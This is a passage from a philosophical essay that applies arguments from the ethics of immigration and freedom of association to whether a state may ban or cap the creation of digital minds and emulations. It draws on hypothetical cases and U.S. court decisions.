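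Distance also matters less for digital minds than for migrants. Somin points out that someone barred from the United States cannot do anything there that requires her presence. Remote work helps only a little, since only about 18 to 26 percent of workers in advanced economies can work remotely three or more days a week, according to data he cites. A digital mind could do nearly everything remotely. If Owen's country banned emulations but let residents contact those abroad, he could rent a server in another country and talk to his mother every evening. A human mother without a visa can call too, but a call is a poor replacement for having her in the house. An emulation without a robot body would appear on a screen wherever the server was. A worldwide moratorium would remove the option of a server abroad.

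Enforcement can also restrict the freedom of people who have no interest in the relationship. Somin cites the political scientist Jacqueline Stevens, who estimates that the federal government detained or deported about 4,000 American citizens in 2010 while looking for people without a right to stay. To enforce a ban on emulations, officials would have to find out what people were running on their computers. They could ignore most households if an emulation needed an unusually large machine, but if it could run on an ordinary desktop, they would have to either search a great many innocent people's computers or leave the ban largely unenforced.

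### Wellman's reply about territory

Wellman accepts that the community's right limits the rights of owners. In *The Libertarian Case for Open Borders*, Wellman (2011) suggests that a state cannot have freedom of association without restricting its citizens' individual rights. He replies that property rights were never unlimited.

A state has to govern a continuous territory, which requires binding people who never agreed to its authority. If Owen had complete control over his house, he could ignore tax law, shelter a fugitive or declare the garden independent. Wellman argues in his 2008 article that anyone who insists on unlimited property rights has to accept anarchism, because whenever a group decides something together, individual owners lose the power to decide it alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of criminal law. Few people think each owner may enforce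 it on her own land, and if owners must defer to the state about crime, it is unclear why they shouldn't also defer about admitting foreigners.

The comparison with criminal law shows that the state's authority sometimes overrides an owner's, but we need a reason to think it does here. Owners defer on criminal law because a suspect has a right to a fair trial, which an angry landowner is unlikely to provide. That reason doesn't apply to guests. The state has just as much territorial authority when Owen invites his cousin to stay, yet it may not forbid the visit. Laegaard makes a related point that theories on which a state holds its territory because it protects individual rights are attractive, but have difficulty explaining a right to control immigration, which he thinks needs a further justification.

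Wellman also argues that a community cannot let immigrants settle and then give them a lesser grade of citizenship. If he is right, an owner who invites a foreigner to live with her permanently also adds a member to her neighbours' political community. (Wellman objects less to invitations for a limited visit.) In *Does Being a Libertarian Entail a Necessary Commitment to Open Borders?*, Protheroe explains why residence leads to membership by drawing on Carens's later work. People who stay in a place start careers and families there, and over time they acquire a moral claim to a say in its laws. So a community that wants to control its political membership has to control who settles.

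A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2019) objects that migrants come to deal with willing individuals and don't plan to associate with the state. That is probably true of most migrants. But if Protheroe is right about long residence, their plans matter little, because they may acquire a claim to political membership even if they never wanted one.

Wellman's point about territory applies to Owen without much change. His study lies within the state's jurisdiction, and the police may stop him from committing fraud on his computer. The emulation especially needs the state to have authority over the house, because otherwise nobody could protect her from Owen. The point about permanence may apply more strongly to her than to a human guest. A human lodger eventually dies, whereas an emulation could outlive Owen and need someone else to keep the machine running.

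Owen can still dispute the claim that he is adding a member. Owen's mother was a citizen for seventy years, while a foreigner was never part of the community. If the emulation is his mother, he would be bringing a member back. If it is a new person who resembles her, Wellman's argument applies to it much as it would to a stranger. Either way, owning the house isn't enough to defeat the limit. But his ownership does count against the limit, and the community needs a reason that concerns this kind of guest.

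### Whether citizens own the country together

A defender of exclusion can also reverse the property argument by claiming that a country belongs to its citizens much as the house belongs to Owen. The political theorist Ryan Pevnick (2011) argues that citizens own their state's institutions because they built and maintained them, for instance by obeying the law and paying taxes. As owners, they may decide whom to share them with. Stephen Kershnar has defended exclusion along similar lines. Anna Stilz and others doubt that anyone can own political institutions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

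Even if citizens can own their state's institutions, Owen can use Pevnick's account in his favor. His mother obeyed the law and paid taxes for most of her life, so she owned a share. If the emulation is his mother, it is hard to see why she should lose that share. If the emulation is someone new, Pevnick's account already has to allow for newborn citizens, who have contributed nothing yet and seem to inherit a share from earlier citizens. The freight company's worker has no such history, though it might pay a good deal of tax later.

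Collective ownership also threatens the individual owners who appeal to it. Carens observes that a group that owns its land together may redistribute it as it likes, so property would no longer protect anyone from the majority. Nozick explicitly denies that a nation's land is the collective property of its citizens. A post on EconLog adds that if a country really were collective property, there would be a strong case for regulating it as a dangerous monopolist. Comparing the state to a homeowner raises a similar problem. In an example from a post in Reason, a homeowner may allow only Muslim prayer in his house, and a state with the same powers over its territory could impose that rule on everyone there.

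Waldron (2017), in *Exclusion*, examines the idea of the state as owner most closely. He asks who owns Blackacre, lawyers' traditional name for an imaginary piece of land, if the sovereign of Freedonia owns all of Freedonia. If the sovereign does, the private owner holds Blackacre only with the sovereign's permission, as under feudalism or communism. If the private owner does, the sovereign's authority over Blackacre must be something other than ownership, and Waldron thinks it is responsibility. A modern state makes rules about land, taxes it and occasionally takes it on behalf of the people under its authority. This account doesn't specify which people the state is responsible for, so it doesn't settle whom the state may keep out.

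Waldron notes, as Vinx does about mergers, that a sovereign's claim against other sovereigns need not hold against a private person who wants to move in. He also discusses Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century writer on international law who derived a right to forbid entry from the sovereign's "domain" over its land. Vattel also thought a sovereign could stop useful workmen from leaving, which few defenders of border controls would accept today.

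States do own some land outright, including roads, pavements and parks. Immigrants rely on these places when they arrive, so a state might claim that owning them entitles it to keep immigrants out. Waldron replies that the state holds these places for anyone to use, so a right to turn foreigners away would need some other basis. Even if owning the streets could justify a limit on immigration, it could not justify a limit on hosting Owen's mother, who would live in a machine in a private study.

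The defender could also appeal to communal ownership, of which Waldron distinguishes two forms. A named group of co-owners may exclude others, but it is then just a large private club. A sovereign community holds its land for the benefit of everyone who has a life to make there. Suppose a people has lived for generations in a forest, unknown to the state whose territory it is in. A club that discovered them would owe them no share, but a sovereign community would have to take responsibility for them. Similarly, Waldron thinks a child who becomes conscious in a place has a presumptive right to be there, whether or not the state counts the child as a citizen.

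An emulation that wakes up on Owen's computer is in some ways like that child. She did not choose where to wake up, and if Owen broke the law by starting the program, the offence was his. Waldron's presumption would then give the state a reason not to delete or expel her. But the presumption protects someone who is already there, so it can't show that Owen had a right to start the program.

### Hardware instead of land

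An emulation uses memory and processor time on a machine, which takes up a room just as a human guest does. The state already has jurisdiction over that room, so running a mind on the machine doesn't create a territory that nobody governs.

But the comparison with territory fails when the guest moves. Given a fast enough connection, Owen could send his mother to a data centre abroad in an afternoon, and if he left the original running, she would be in both countries at once. Border guards could not prevent this, so a government that wanted to control who settled would have to regulate what machines run, perhaps with licences or inspections.

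Ownership of hardware is also a poor guide to who should get to host an emulation. Many people rent their computing from large companies. If Owen did so, the server would belong to the company, and on Nozick's view the company could decide whether to host his mother. If every such company refused to run emulations, Owen would be no better off than under a ban, yet nobody would have violated his property rights. Carens notes that immigrants would face the same kind of limit in a Nozickean world, where poor foreigners could not afford to live in the affluent suburbs, except as servants. The property claim is most useful to people who can afford a big enough machine of their own.

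Owning a machine outright doesn't entitle someone to run whatever they like on it, just as owning a printing press doesn't entitle someone to print banknotes. The closest thing to a legal right to do so with computers is Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, which protects people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. Government restrictions on this must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The Act's examples of such interests include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centres. The Act also requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure controlled by an AI system.

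If Owen lived in Montana, the Act would help him against a county that banned emulations merely because most residents disliked the idea. It would help less against the state legislature, because a state ban on running emulations might make his purpose unlawful, and because the Act is an ordinary statute that a later legislature can amend. The Act's examples of compelling interests leave out the welfare of a mind inside the machine, though the list is not exhaustive and a court might still accept that interest. But the Act protects the owner and user of a computer, and nothing in it suggests that the program might have rights too.

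### Owning the machine and owning the guest

Everything the emulation of Owen's mother thinks and remembers is stored on his hardware. If his ownership of the machine covers whatever runs on it, he has a very strong claim against the limit, because what he does with his own software is no more the majority's business than what he writes in his diary. But the same right would make his mother his property, so he would also be entitled to pause her, edit her memories, copy her or sell her.

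Libertarians have particular reason to reject this. As Protheroe explains, their case for property starts from self-ownership: a person owns herself, and therefore her labour and what she makes with it. If the emulation is a person, she owns herself too, and Owen owns only the machine. So he can't say that what runs on his computer is only his business, because it is also hers.

Owen might compare himself to a landlord, who owns the flat but not the tenant. The comparison is reasonable, but it gives him less freedom than he might hope. A landlord may end a tenancy because the tenant can live somewhere else. If Owen switches off the computer, his mother can't go anywhere unless somebody has arranged to move her. He therefore owes her more care than a landlord owes a tenant, and the state may reasonably ask, before he starts the program, who may copy her and what will happen to her when he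 dies. A licence with these conditions would be compatible with his owning the machine, but a complete ban would need a stronger reason.

The freight company has the same difficulty with contracts, because it can appeal to freedom of contract only if it gives up its claim to own the digital worker. Somin borrows Nozick's description of economic freedom as "capitalist acts between consenting adults". A worker that the company can rewrite whenever it turns down a job isn't consenting to anything, and the company is using it as equipment. If the worker can refuse, the company has to offer terms the worker will accept, which may include wages and a limit on copies.

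Owen can cite an agreement, since his mother consented to the scan before she died. She could leave him the recording of her brain, as she could the house, but not a person. If the emulation is someone new, she never agreed to live in Owen's study. Even if she is his mother, who did agree, she may change her mind.

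## The claim from equal basic liberties

Owen can object to a ban on emulations without a theory of property, by pointing to what his neighbours already do without the majority's permission. One has converted to Buddhism, another prints pamphlets attacking the government, and a third has six children. They all change the country a little, and plenty of people dislike the changes, but in a liberal country the majority may not stop them. Owen can ask why emulations should be treated differently.

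Speech, religion and reproductive choice are *basic liberties*, freedoms that liberals allow the state to restrict only for especially strong reasons. In *Liberalism or Immigration Restrictions, But Not Both*, the philosophers Freiman and Hidalgo (2016), who favour open borders, argue that if the standard arguments for keeping foreigners out succeeded, they would also justify limits on speech, religion and births. They conclude that no one can consistently accept both those arguments and liberalism.

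### The dilemma about borders

The argument begins with a presumption of liberty: whoever wants to restrict a freedom has to justify the restriction, and people don't have to justify using the freedom. On the standard that Joshi (2018) explains in *Is Liberalism Committed to Its Own Demise?*, the justification must itself concern liberty. The state may stop you from becoming a hitman, because hitmen interfere with other people's liberties, but it may not stop you from becoming a painter on the grounds that you would add more to GDP in another job.

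This does not yet show that moving to another country is a protected freedom. According to Weltman (2020), in *Illiberal Immigrants and Liberalism's Commitment to Its Own Demise*, Freiman and Hidalgo argue for that mostly indirectly, by claiming that freedom of association and of occupation depend on freedom of movement. Suppose a woman in Newark has a job offer in Los Angeles, where her fiancé lives, and the government forbids her to move. Few liberals would be satisfied if the government assured her that she could still work and marry in New Jersey. If the job and the fiancé were in Vancouver instead, a ban on moving there would deprive her of the same things, so a liberal who objects only to the first ban has to explain why the border matters.

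The next step is to compare immigration with speech and reproduction. A mostly Catholic country could become mostly Buddhist because Buddhists immigrate, because Buddhist citizens persuade their neighbours, or because Buddhist families have more children than Catholic ones. The country ends up the same in each case, so if citizens have a right to control their community's character, it would seem to cover all three. But a liberal state may not ban Buddhist preaching or cap Buddhist births just because most people want the country to stay Catholic. So such a right can't be what entitles the state to keep Buddhist immigrants out.

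Hidalgo, in *Unjust Borders*, develops the comparison by imagining ChangeLand, a liberal democracy where many citizens hold conservative views. Reformers persuade more and more people to accept gay relationships and sex outside marriage. A growing number of Catholics convert to Buddhism. A small Muslim minority has more children than average, and other citizens mix with its members and take up some of their practices. None of this does serious harm, but the conservatives hate it. They propose to censor the reformers, restrict Buddhist gatherings and limit how many children couples may have, justifying all three measures by appeal to the citizens' right to shape their society's future.

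Hidalgo thinks the traditionalists reason correctly from a false premise, and he makes the same point about each version of the right. If the state resembles a private association, as Wellman holds, it should be able to regulate its members as associations do. Brigham Young University, for example, forbids its students to grow beards. If citizens own their country together, they should be able to set rules as restaurant owners do, and a restaurant owner may ban swearing and baggy trousers. But hardly anyone thinks a state may ban beards, swearing or baggy trousers merely because it is like a university or a restaurant.

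Hidalgo accepts that a state may restrict liberty to prevent harm to others, but he denies that a majority may restrict liberty simply to keep their community the way they like it. Someone who wants to ban digital minds because they would be dangerous can therefore accept everything he says about ChangeLand.

Open Borders suggests that Wellman could treat the freedom to have children as important enough to defeat the community's presumptive right. He could say the same of freedom of speech, but he would then have to show that the claims of immigrants and their hosts are weaker. Freiman and Hidalgo deny that any difference between immigration and the other freedoms makes those claims weaker, and most of the replies to them propose such a difference.

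### Whether movement is a basic liberty

Joshi doubts that liberals demand a liberty-based reason for every restriction. A cigarette tax restricts smokers' liberty, usually for the sake of their health or the public finances. Occupational licences keep people out of medicine and law so that patients and clients can trust those who practise. Zoning laws may stop an owner from building something because it would be ugly. A minimum wage limits freedom of association, since it forbids an employer to hire someone at a lower wage that they would gladly accept. Joshi says that if the minimum wage can be defended as only a condition on hiring, a visa requirement can be defended in the same way, as only a condition on moving.

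The comparison between visa rules and a minimum wage isn't entirely fair, because an employer can satisfy a minimum wage by paying more, whereas a foreigner who fits no visa category can do nothing. But the example of zoning seriously weakens the argument. A town that forbids ugly buildings is controlling its own character, and few liberals think this makes it illiberal. The majority's taste can therefore justify some restrictions, but not restrictions on basic liberties, so the dilemma depends on whether freedom to associate with outsiders is a basic liberty.

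A defender of border controls can say that freedom to immigrate isn't a basic liberty, because movement protects less important interests than speech or religion. Hidalgo replies that millions of people have moved from poor democracies such as India to rich authoritarian states such as Saudi Arabia, which suggests that many people value the freedom to immigrate more than free speech. This is weak evidence, because somebody who gives up political freedom for a salary shows how badly he needs the salary, and liberals do not usually decide how much protection a freedom deserves by asking what poor people would trade for it.

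His argument from importance at the margin is better. Even if speech matters more than immigration overall, one act of speech can matter less than one person's move. Few citizens have a strong interest in publishing a book that promotes the Jedi religion, or in having more than five children. Someone who hopes to join his wife abroad has a much stronger interest in moving. If self-determination can override that interest, it should be able to override the weaker ones, and a liberal state could then ban the Jedi book.

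The defender may answer that liberals protect speech as a whole rather than assessing each book, partly because they don't trust officials to decide which books matter. The Jedi book is then protected even though it might not have qualified on its own. This is a good reply, but it only changes the question from how important particular acts are to which freedoms to protect as a whole.

On the political philosopher John Rawls's influential test, basic liberties are those people need to develop and exercise two moral powers: the capacity to form and pursue a conception of what makes life worthwhile, and the capacity to cooperate with others on fair terms. Joshi points out that someone living in the United States can develop both powers without being free to settle in Canada, Brazil or India. If that is right, freedom to move across a border isn't normally a basic liberty, and the argument from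 the woman in Newark has less force against Rawls than it first appears to.

Freiman and Hidalgo have since conceded much of this. In *Only Libertarianism Can Provide a Robust Justification for Open Borders*, they say that liberal egalitarians, who combine strong civil liberties with a concern for economic equality, recognise only limited rights of association. On this view, a citizen can exercise her moral powers even if the state keeps out some of her foreign relatives, colleagues and fellow believers, and the freedom of employers to choose their workers and landlords their tenants is not a basic liberty. They conclude that only libertarianism can justify open borders robustly, meaning in nearly all realistic circumstances.

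This is awkward for Owen, who turned to basic liberties because most people reject Nozick's account of property. If Freiman and Hidalgo are right, he must either return to libertarian premises or accept an argument that works only in some circumstances. Such an argument may be enough for him, because he only has to show that a particular ban wrongs him, whereas a campaigner for a universal human right to immigrate wants a principle that holds in every country and at all times.

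Freiman and Hidalgo also describe a case that makes Rawls's test look too narrow. Suppose a state forbids a believer to invite one more person to join her congregation. She can still worship, think about how to live and cooperate fairly with others, so her moral powers are probably safe. Yet most of us would say that the state should not interfere. Ruth could make the same argument about her companion. She could no doubt form a conception of the good life without him, but that seems a poor reason to keep him away from her.

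### Change from inside and outside

Another reply accepts that movement matters but distinguishes changes by where they come from. The political theorist David Miller argues that people may welcome new elements of culture from abroad and still have an interest in resisting changes that outsiders force on them. On this view, a society is changing itself when its citizens convert to Buddhism or have large families, but the arrival of foreigners brings change from outside, which the citizens may refuse.

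Hidalgo answers that the distinction is hard to draw. A religious conservative in ChangeLand didn't choose the reforms and can't prevent them, so to him they are as much an imposition as immigration would be. Hidalgo then supposes that the reformers got their ideas from a liberal country next door. The change now has an external cause, but ChangeLand still may not censor foreign speech or stop its citizens from listening to it or repeating it. For instance, it may not seize imported books even if they are turning the young against the church.

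The imported books show that a foreign origin is not enough to justify a restriction. Miller could reply that a book works by persuasion and anyone may close it, whereas an immigrant adds a person to the society whatever existing citizens think of his opinions. That difference is real, but births also add people, and parents may have children without persuading their neighbours first. To separate immigration from both books and births, Miller has to say that a community may control a change only when it both comes from outside and adds people. This fits most liberals' judgments about the cases, but it would be more convincing with some explanation of why the two features together justify control when neither is enough alone.

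One possible explanation is that to control births, a state has to coerce its own citizens in their most private decisions, while border controls mostly coerce people who live elsewhere. But the complaint on behalf of insiders is that border controls coerce citizens too.

### Restrictions to protect liberal institutions

Joshi's main argument is that a liberal state may restrict movement across its borders to protect other liberties, even if crossing borders is itself an important liberty. He imagines two countries. Liberal Democracy has ten million people, who enjoy freedom of speech, freedom of religion and sexual freedom. Theocracy has two hundred million, most of whom support executing blasphemers, criminalising gay sex and treating women as second-class citizens. Liberal Democracy is twenty times richer per person, so if it dropped its visa rules, about half of Theocracy's population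 would move there within five years.

Joshi then assumes that norms are sticky, so if a hundred million newcomers arrive within five years and live in communities of their own, they mostly keep their beliefs. They outnumber the original residents ten to one. Even without votes, they change how people behave. Atheists keep quiet, women dress differently to avoid harassment, and gay people hide their relationships. If the newcomers can vote, they can also elect politicians who rewrite the laws. Joshi concludes that Liberal Democracy has a reason based on liberty to keep them out, because it would otherwise lose its liberties.

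He doesn't claim that any real country is in this position. He argues that liberalism can't require open borders in all circumstances unless the freedom to cross a border is absolute, and almost no moral rule is absolute. For example, you should normally keep a promise to meet someone for lunch, but not if breaking it is the only way to stop a murder. The danger doesn't have to be certain either, since liberals accept restrictions on drunk driving although most drunk drivers get home without killing anyone.

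One objection is that this would also permit a state to silence or expel illiberal citizens. Joshi replies that turning someone away at the border needs less justification than deporting a long-term resident, and that governments are more likely to abuse a power over speech than a power over immigration.

Weltman criticizes both answers. He argues that keeping someone out can be as bad as deporting them if they face death where they are. Governments have also abused their powers over immigration. A mass deportation of Mexicans from the United States in the 1950s swept up many American citizens. Finally, Weltman objects that if only the risk of abuse protects citizens' speech, a liberal state could in principle take away the rights of most of its people whenever it found a safe way to do so, and he doubts that such a state is liberal.

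Weltman's larger claim is that we have to weigh the rights on both sides. Suppose a liberal country during the Holocaust could either admit thousands of Jewish refugees, and become illiberal but otherwise decent as a result, or send them back to the Nazis. He thinks it should have admitted them. He also imagines that the hundred million illiberal people in Joshi's example are existing citizens who have turned against liberalism. The state stops being liberal whether it takes away their rights or lets them vote liberalism out. Liberals of every kind therefore have to accept that liberal states can sometimes fail, so this possibility is not a particular problem for those who favour open borders.

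Weltman suggests that liberal countries could avoid the choice by sharing the immigrants among them, or by giving enough aid that fewer people want to leave Theocracy. If a state must close its border to survive, it should admit that it has compromised its liberalism, just as it would if it had to censor people. Joshi would presumably call the same policy liberal, though this disagreement might matter little to the foreigners it excludes.

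In their later paper, Freiman and Hidalgo come closer to Joshi than one might expect. They accept that any plausible theory suspends ordinary rights to prevent a disaster, but they demand strong evidence that the disaster would happen and that the restriction is necessary to prevent it. They also recommend what economists call keyhole solutions, which address a specific problem and leave the freedom in place. If immigration strained the public finances, for example, a state could charge immigrants higher taxes instead of refusing them entry.

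Joshi's argument therefore does not support a majority that wants to refuse newcomers without giving a reason. His Liberal Democracy may close its border because of what it knows about Theocracy, and it would lose that reason if the facts were different. This power is much narrower than the one Wellman claims.

### A change that citizens make themselves

Applied to digital minds, the argument from basic liberties has four steps.

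1. If the right to control a community's character justifies a creation limit, then it can override insiders' freedom to create digital minds and live with them.
2. If it can override that freedom, it can also override freedom of speech, religion and reproduction.
3. It can't override those.
4. So it doesn't justify the creation limit.

Step 3 doesn't mention digital minds, so anyone who accepted it for ChangeLand should accept it here. Step 1 holds because a creation limit restricts what insiders may do. Step 2 is harder to defend. In the immigration debate, it relied on the claim that associating with foreigners is on a par with speech and reproduction, and those foreigners already exist. Ruth would need to show that making her companion is part of associating with him, or that it resembles having a child closely enough to deserve similar protection. Neither follows from anything Freiman,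 Hidalgo or their critics say about immigrants. Step 2 would be much easier to defend if the companion already existed and the state forbade Ruth to live with him.

Miller's distinction supports the majority's case less here than it did against immigrants. The developers who want to build a settlement are citizens, and so are the engineers they would hire. If digital people become a large part of the country's population, the country will have changed through its own members' choices, as ChangeLand did. Even the stricter version of the distinction does not cover digital people, because creating a digital mind adds someone to the society from inside, as a birth does.

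The majority could answer that a digital mind isn't domestic merely because someone switched it on in a local data centre. A foreign company may have designed it and trained it on text from all over the world. But a citizen who writes a novel has usually read foreign authors, and we don't consider her novel foreign. Miller's distinction fits better when a resident imports a mind from a company abroad with its character already formed. The distinction could therefore support a law against importing such minds even if it couldn't support a law against making them.

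An emulation of Owen's mother is likely to have little effect on the country's character, because her opinions are already part of the culture that the majority wants to preserve. Emulations might even help preserve that culture, since opinions would change more slowly in a country with many emulated grandparents than in one whose older generations died.

The argument from importance at the margin also applies here, but it favours some insiders over others. Owen's interest in having his mother back is surely stronger than most people's interest in publishing a book about the Jedi, so if a majority may override his interest, it should also be able to ban the book. The freight company's first digital route planner may matter a good deal to the business, but each further copy matters less, and its interest in running a four-thousandth is slight. On Rawls's view, the company's freedom to hire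 wasn't a basic liberty in the first place.

Joshi's reply may be stronger against digital minds than against immigrants, because digital minds could arrive faster. His example depends on half the population of a very large country moving within five years, and those people would need transport, housing and food. A digital mind needs hardware and electricity. Nobody knows what running one would cost, so nobody knows how quickly their population could grow. But if a country of ten million humans had a thousand digital minds, and their number doubled every month, they would outnumber the humans after fourteen months. A society that can absorb newcomers over two generations may not be able to do so in fourteen months. If Joshi is right that norms persist more easily when people arrive together, the speed of arrival matters as much as the number who arrive.

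Joshi's argument depends on the newcomers' values as well as on speed. The immigrants from Theocracy were dangerous because they believed in executing blasphemers. Digital minds would have the values their makers gave them or values they formed later, and these might be more liberal than their neighbours'. Ten million emulations of Liberal Democracy's citizens would hold roughly the opinions those citizens already held. A liberal should worry more about ten million copies of one mind that all favour the company that made them. Such a population could be more uniform than any group of immigrants, and a single firm could have chosen its opinions. A majority that relies on this argument has to say which of these populations it expects and why.

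His two answers about illiberal citizens also have conflicting implications for a creation limit. The limit deports nobody, which counts in its favour if prevention needs less justification than expulsion. But it operates entirely inside the country, and a power to search private computers for forbidden minds seems at least as easy to abuse as a power over speech.

Weltman's best example against Joshi, and for weighing rights on both sides, is the refugee who will die if the state turns her away. A digital mind that nobody has created is in no such danger and may have no complaint at all, so a state deciding whether to limit creation may have only the insiders' freedom to weigh against the threat to its institutions. This makes the limit easier to justify than a closed border. Once the minds exist, removing them is much harder to justify, because the state would have to delete them or find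 another country willing to run them. So if a liberal society is going to limit their number, it has a strong reason to do so early.

This creates a problem for Freiman and Hidalgo's demand for strong evidence. The best evidence about how digital minds would affect free institutions would come from living alongside a large number of them, and by then it would be too late to prevent their creation without affecting anybody's existing rights. Yet if a state may act on speculation whenever the evidence would arrive late, it could restrict almost any new technology or religion. The most reasonable answer to both concerns seems to be a keyhole solution, in which the state limits how many copies of one mind anybody may run, or how fast the total may grow, and relaxes the limit as it learns more. The freight company would probably reach a cap on copies within a week, while Owen, who wants one emulation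 of one person, might never be affected by it.

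## How much a marriage, a job or an invitation weighs

A cap that stops the freight company at its four-thousandth worker but doesn't restrict Owen is easier to accept than one that restricts Owen but not the company. Most people would say this is because a mother matters more than one more route planner. The insider's objection as it stands can't explain the difference, because it gives all associations the same weight. If some relationships deserve more protection than others, the strength of the objection depends on who is making it.

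### Intimate and expressive association

American constitutional law already ranks associations in this way. In *Roberts v. United States Jaycees* (1984), the Supreme Court considered whether Minnesota could make the Jaycees, a national organisation for young businessmen, admit women as full members. Justice Brennan distinguished the freedom to form intimate relationships, which tend to be small, selective and secluded, from the freedom of *expressive association*, in which people join together mainly to express a shared point of view. The Court ruled for Minnesota because the Jaycees' chapters were large and took almost any young man who applied, and because admitting women would hardly have changed what the organisation stood for.

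The political theorist Stuart White gives a moral reason for the ranking in *Freedom of Association and the Right to Exclude* (1997). People often cannot follow their conscience, or love anyone, without some control over who else is involved. If a church had to appoint atheists as priests, its members could no longer worship as they believe they should. White concludes that when people need an association for conscience, expression or intimate attachment, there is an especially strong presumption in favour of the exclusions it really needs. Amy Gutmann argues in the introduction to her collection *Freedom of Association* (1998) that freedom to associate always brings some freedom to exclude, but she does not think every group may exclude on the same terms. The Jaycees offered business contacts that women needed as much as men did, and admitting women did not affect anyone's friendships or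 worship.

Sarah Fine uses this ranking against Wellman in *Freedom of Association Is Not the Answer* (2010). A state is not an intimate association, since nearly all its members are strangers. A liberal state is not an expressive one either, because its citizens disagree about religion and politics and are supposed to be free to do so. It therefore lacks the features that give a marriage or a church its strong claim to refuse people. Fine adds that a right to choose members would not by itself explain a state's right to keep people off its territory.

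Wellman had already conceded that freedom of association matters far more to spouses than to compatriots. He thinks compatriots still have a claim, though a weaker one, because they govern the country together. This is a fair answer to anyone who says that states have no claim at all, and a weak claim might be enough to justify excluding a foreigner with no ties to any citizen. But when a citizen wants to marry the foreigner, only the couple's claim is of the kind that deserves special protection.

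The four requests rank very differently. Ruth wants an intimate association, and so does Owen, since his mother is family. The freight company wants a commercial one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as mainly meant to sell goods and services at a profit. The developers are harder to place. If they want to show the world that humans and digital people can live together well, their settlement is partly expressive, and its digital residents are essential to what it expresses. They could publish the idea in a book instead, but most communes would have considered that a poor substitute.

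### Brownlee's narrower freedom

Even intimate association may deserve less protection than this suggests. Kimberley Brownlee (2014) argues in *Freedom of Association: It's Not What You Think* that the freedom is narrower and less valuable than liberals usually suppose.

Brownlee begins with moral permission. You are morally permitted to do something if you have no duty not to do it. She rejects as patently false John Stuart Mill's view that we have a right to choose the company we like best, since the people we like best may not like us. Even consent does not always make an association permissible. A boss has a duty not to start a sexual relationship with an employee, even a willing one, because the employee is badly placed to judge the relationship and could easily be dominated in it.

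Refusing company can also be wrong. When an accident in 2010 trapped 33 Chilean miners underground for 69 days, they had to form close bonds to survive, whether or not they liked each other. In a milder example, a lonely boy called Kevin follows his grumpy neighbour, Mr Gustafson, around because his parents are always at work. Brownlee thinks Mr Gustafson has some duty to put up with him, since Kevin needs the attention and giving it would be little trouble.

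Unlike a permission, a claim-right can protect people even when they act wrongly. Freedom of expression, for instance, protects someone who tells a racist joke. Brownlee finds that the claim-right to form relationships protects few wrongful ones, and that whether it protects them depends partly on the burden on other people. A president whose affair is wrong only because it damages his home life presumably still has a right to it, but two friends have no right to stay in touch if doing so endangers the lives of one friend's children.

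Brownlee also thinks freedom of association matters less than having some company. In her view, helplessly dependent people, such as infants and the very frail, have a right to close companions, though not always ones they would have chosen. Everyone else has a right to a decent opportunity to form close relationships. She cites evidence that chronic loneliness damages health much as chronic hunger or pain does. But she denies that an independent adult has a right to be given a partner, just as nobody has a right to be given a child. At most, people have a right to try for a child and to get some help.

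If Brownlee is right, Ruth has to show that she would not dominate her companion, even if they would both be willing. If she owned the computer he runs on, she would have more power over him than most bosses have over their staff. She could perhaps rule out domination by giving up control of the machine.

Brownlee's argument gives the majority only limited support. She finds that the claim-right *not* to associate is broad, like freedom of speech, and would protect Mr Gustafson even if he wrongly shut his door on Kevin. But it lets him refuse only on his own behalf, and Ruth's neighbours already have that right under the insider's objection. Brownlee also limits her analysis to intimate associations and thinks it probably wouldn't apply unchanged to collective ones, so we can't assume that a country has the same broad right to refuse as an individual.

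Her emphasis on need also gives some people a claim that Ruth may lack. Suppose an old man has outlived his friends and nobody visits him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Japanese care homes that comfort lonely residents with robots that tilt their heads as if in sympathy, and asks whether such machines could meet our need for company. A digital mind might do better, because it could actually care about him. A government that banned digital minds could reply that people ought to visit him instead, but that would be more convincing if it took steps to make sure they did.

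### What courts have told citizens who wanted a particular foreigner

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) concerned American professors who wanted to host a foreign speaker. Ernest Mandel, a Belgian journalist who described himself as a revolutionary Marxist, had accepted an invitation to a 1969 conference at Stanford, and Princeton, Columbia and others then invited him too. American law barred people who advocated communism from entering the country unless the Attorney General granted a waiver. Mandel had received waivers in 1962 and 1968, but this time the Attorney General refused, on the grounds that Mandel had gone beyond the stated purposes of his last visit. Mandel gave his New York talk by telephone. The professors sued, arguing that the refusal violated their own First Amendment right to hear him and debate with him.

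The government replied that they could read his books or listen to him on tape. The Court rejected this argument because face-to-face debate may have qualities that a recording lacks. It accepted that the case involved the professors' First Amendment rights but ruled against them, six to three. The majority held that if the executive gives a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason" for refusing a waiver, courts will not question that reason or weigh it against the citizens' interest.

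The majority thought the professors' argument would cover too many cases, because almost every foreigner whom this law excluded probably had someone in America who wanted to talk to him. If all those people won, the Attorney General's discretion would be worthless. Otherwise, judges would have to compare the size of audiences and the merit of speakers' ideas. In dissent, Justice Douglas pointed out that Mandel's supposed abuse seemed to be speaking at more universities than he had listed on his application.

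A similar case, *Kerry v. Din* (2015, reproduced by FindLaw), came forty-three years later. Fauzia Din had come to the United States as a refugee and become a citizen. Her husband, Kanishka Berashk, was an Afghan who had worked as a civil servant under the Taliban. A consular officer refused him a visa under a provision about terrorist activities and would not explain further. Din claimed that she was entitled to a fuller explanation because the refusal affected her own liberty.

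Din lost five to four, but the five justices in the majority disagreed about why. Justice Scalia and two others held that the government had not deprived her of any liberty. The New York Times reported that he said from the bench that Din "has not been forbidden to enter a marriage". Justices Kennedy and Alito left open whether she had a protected interest. Relying on *Mandel*, they said that even if she did, the government had given a sufficient reason by naming the provision.

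In *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court settled the open question by holding that a citizen has no fundamental liberty interest in the admission of her foreign spouse. Justice Barrett wrote for five justices. Sandra Muñoz, an American citizen, had married Luis Asencio-Cordero, from El Salvador, in 2010. A consular officer refused him a visa in 2015, and the couple eventually learned that officials thought he belonged to the gang MS-13, partly because of his tattoos. The couple denied this and submitted evidence that the tattoos were unrelated to gangs.

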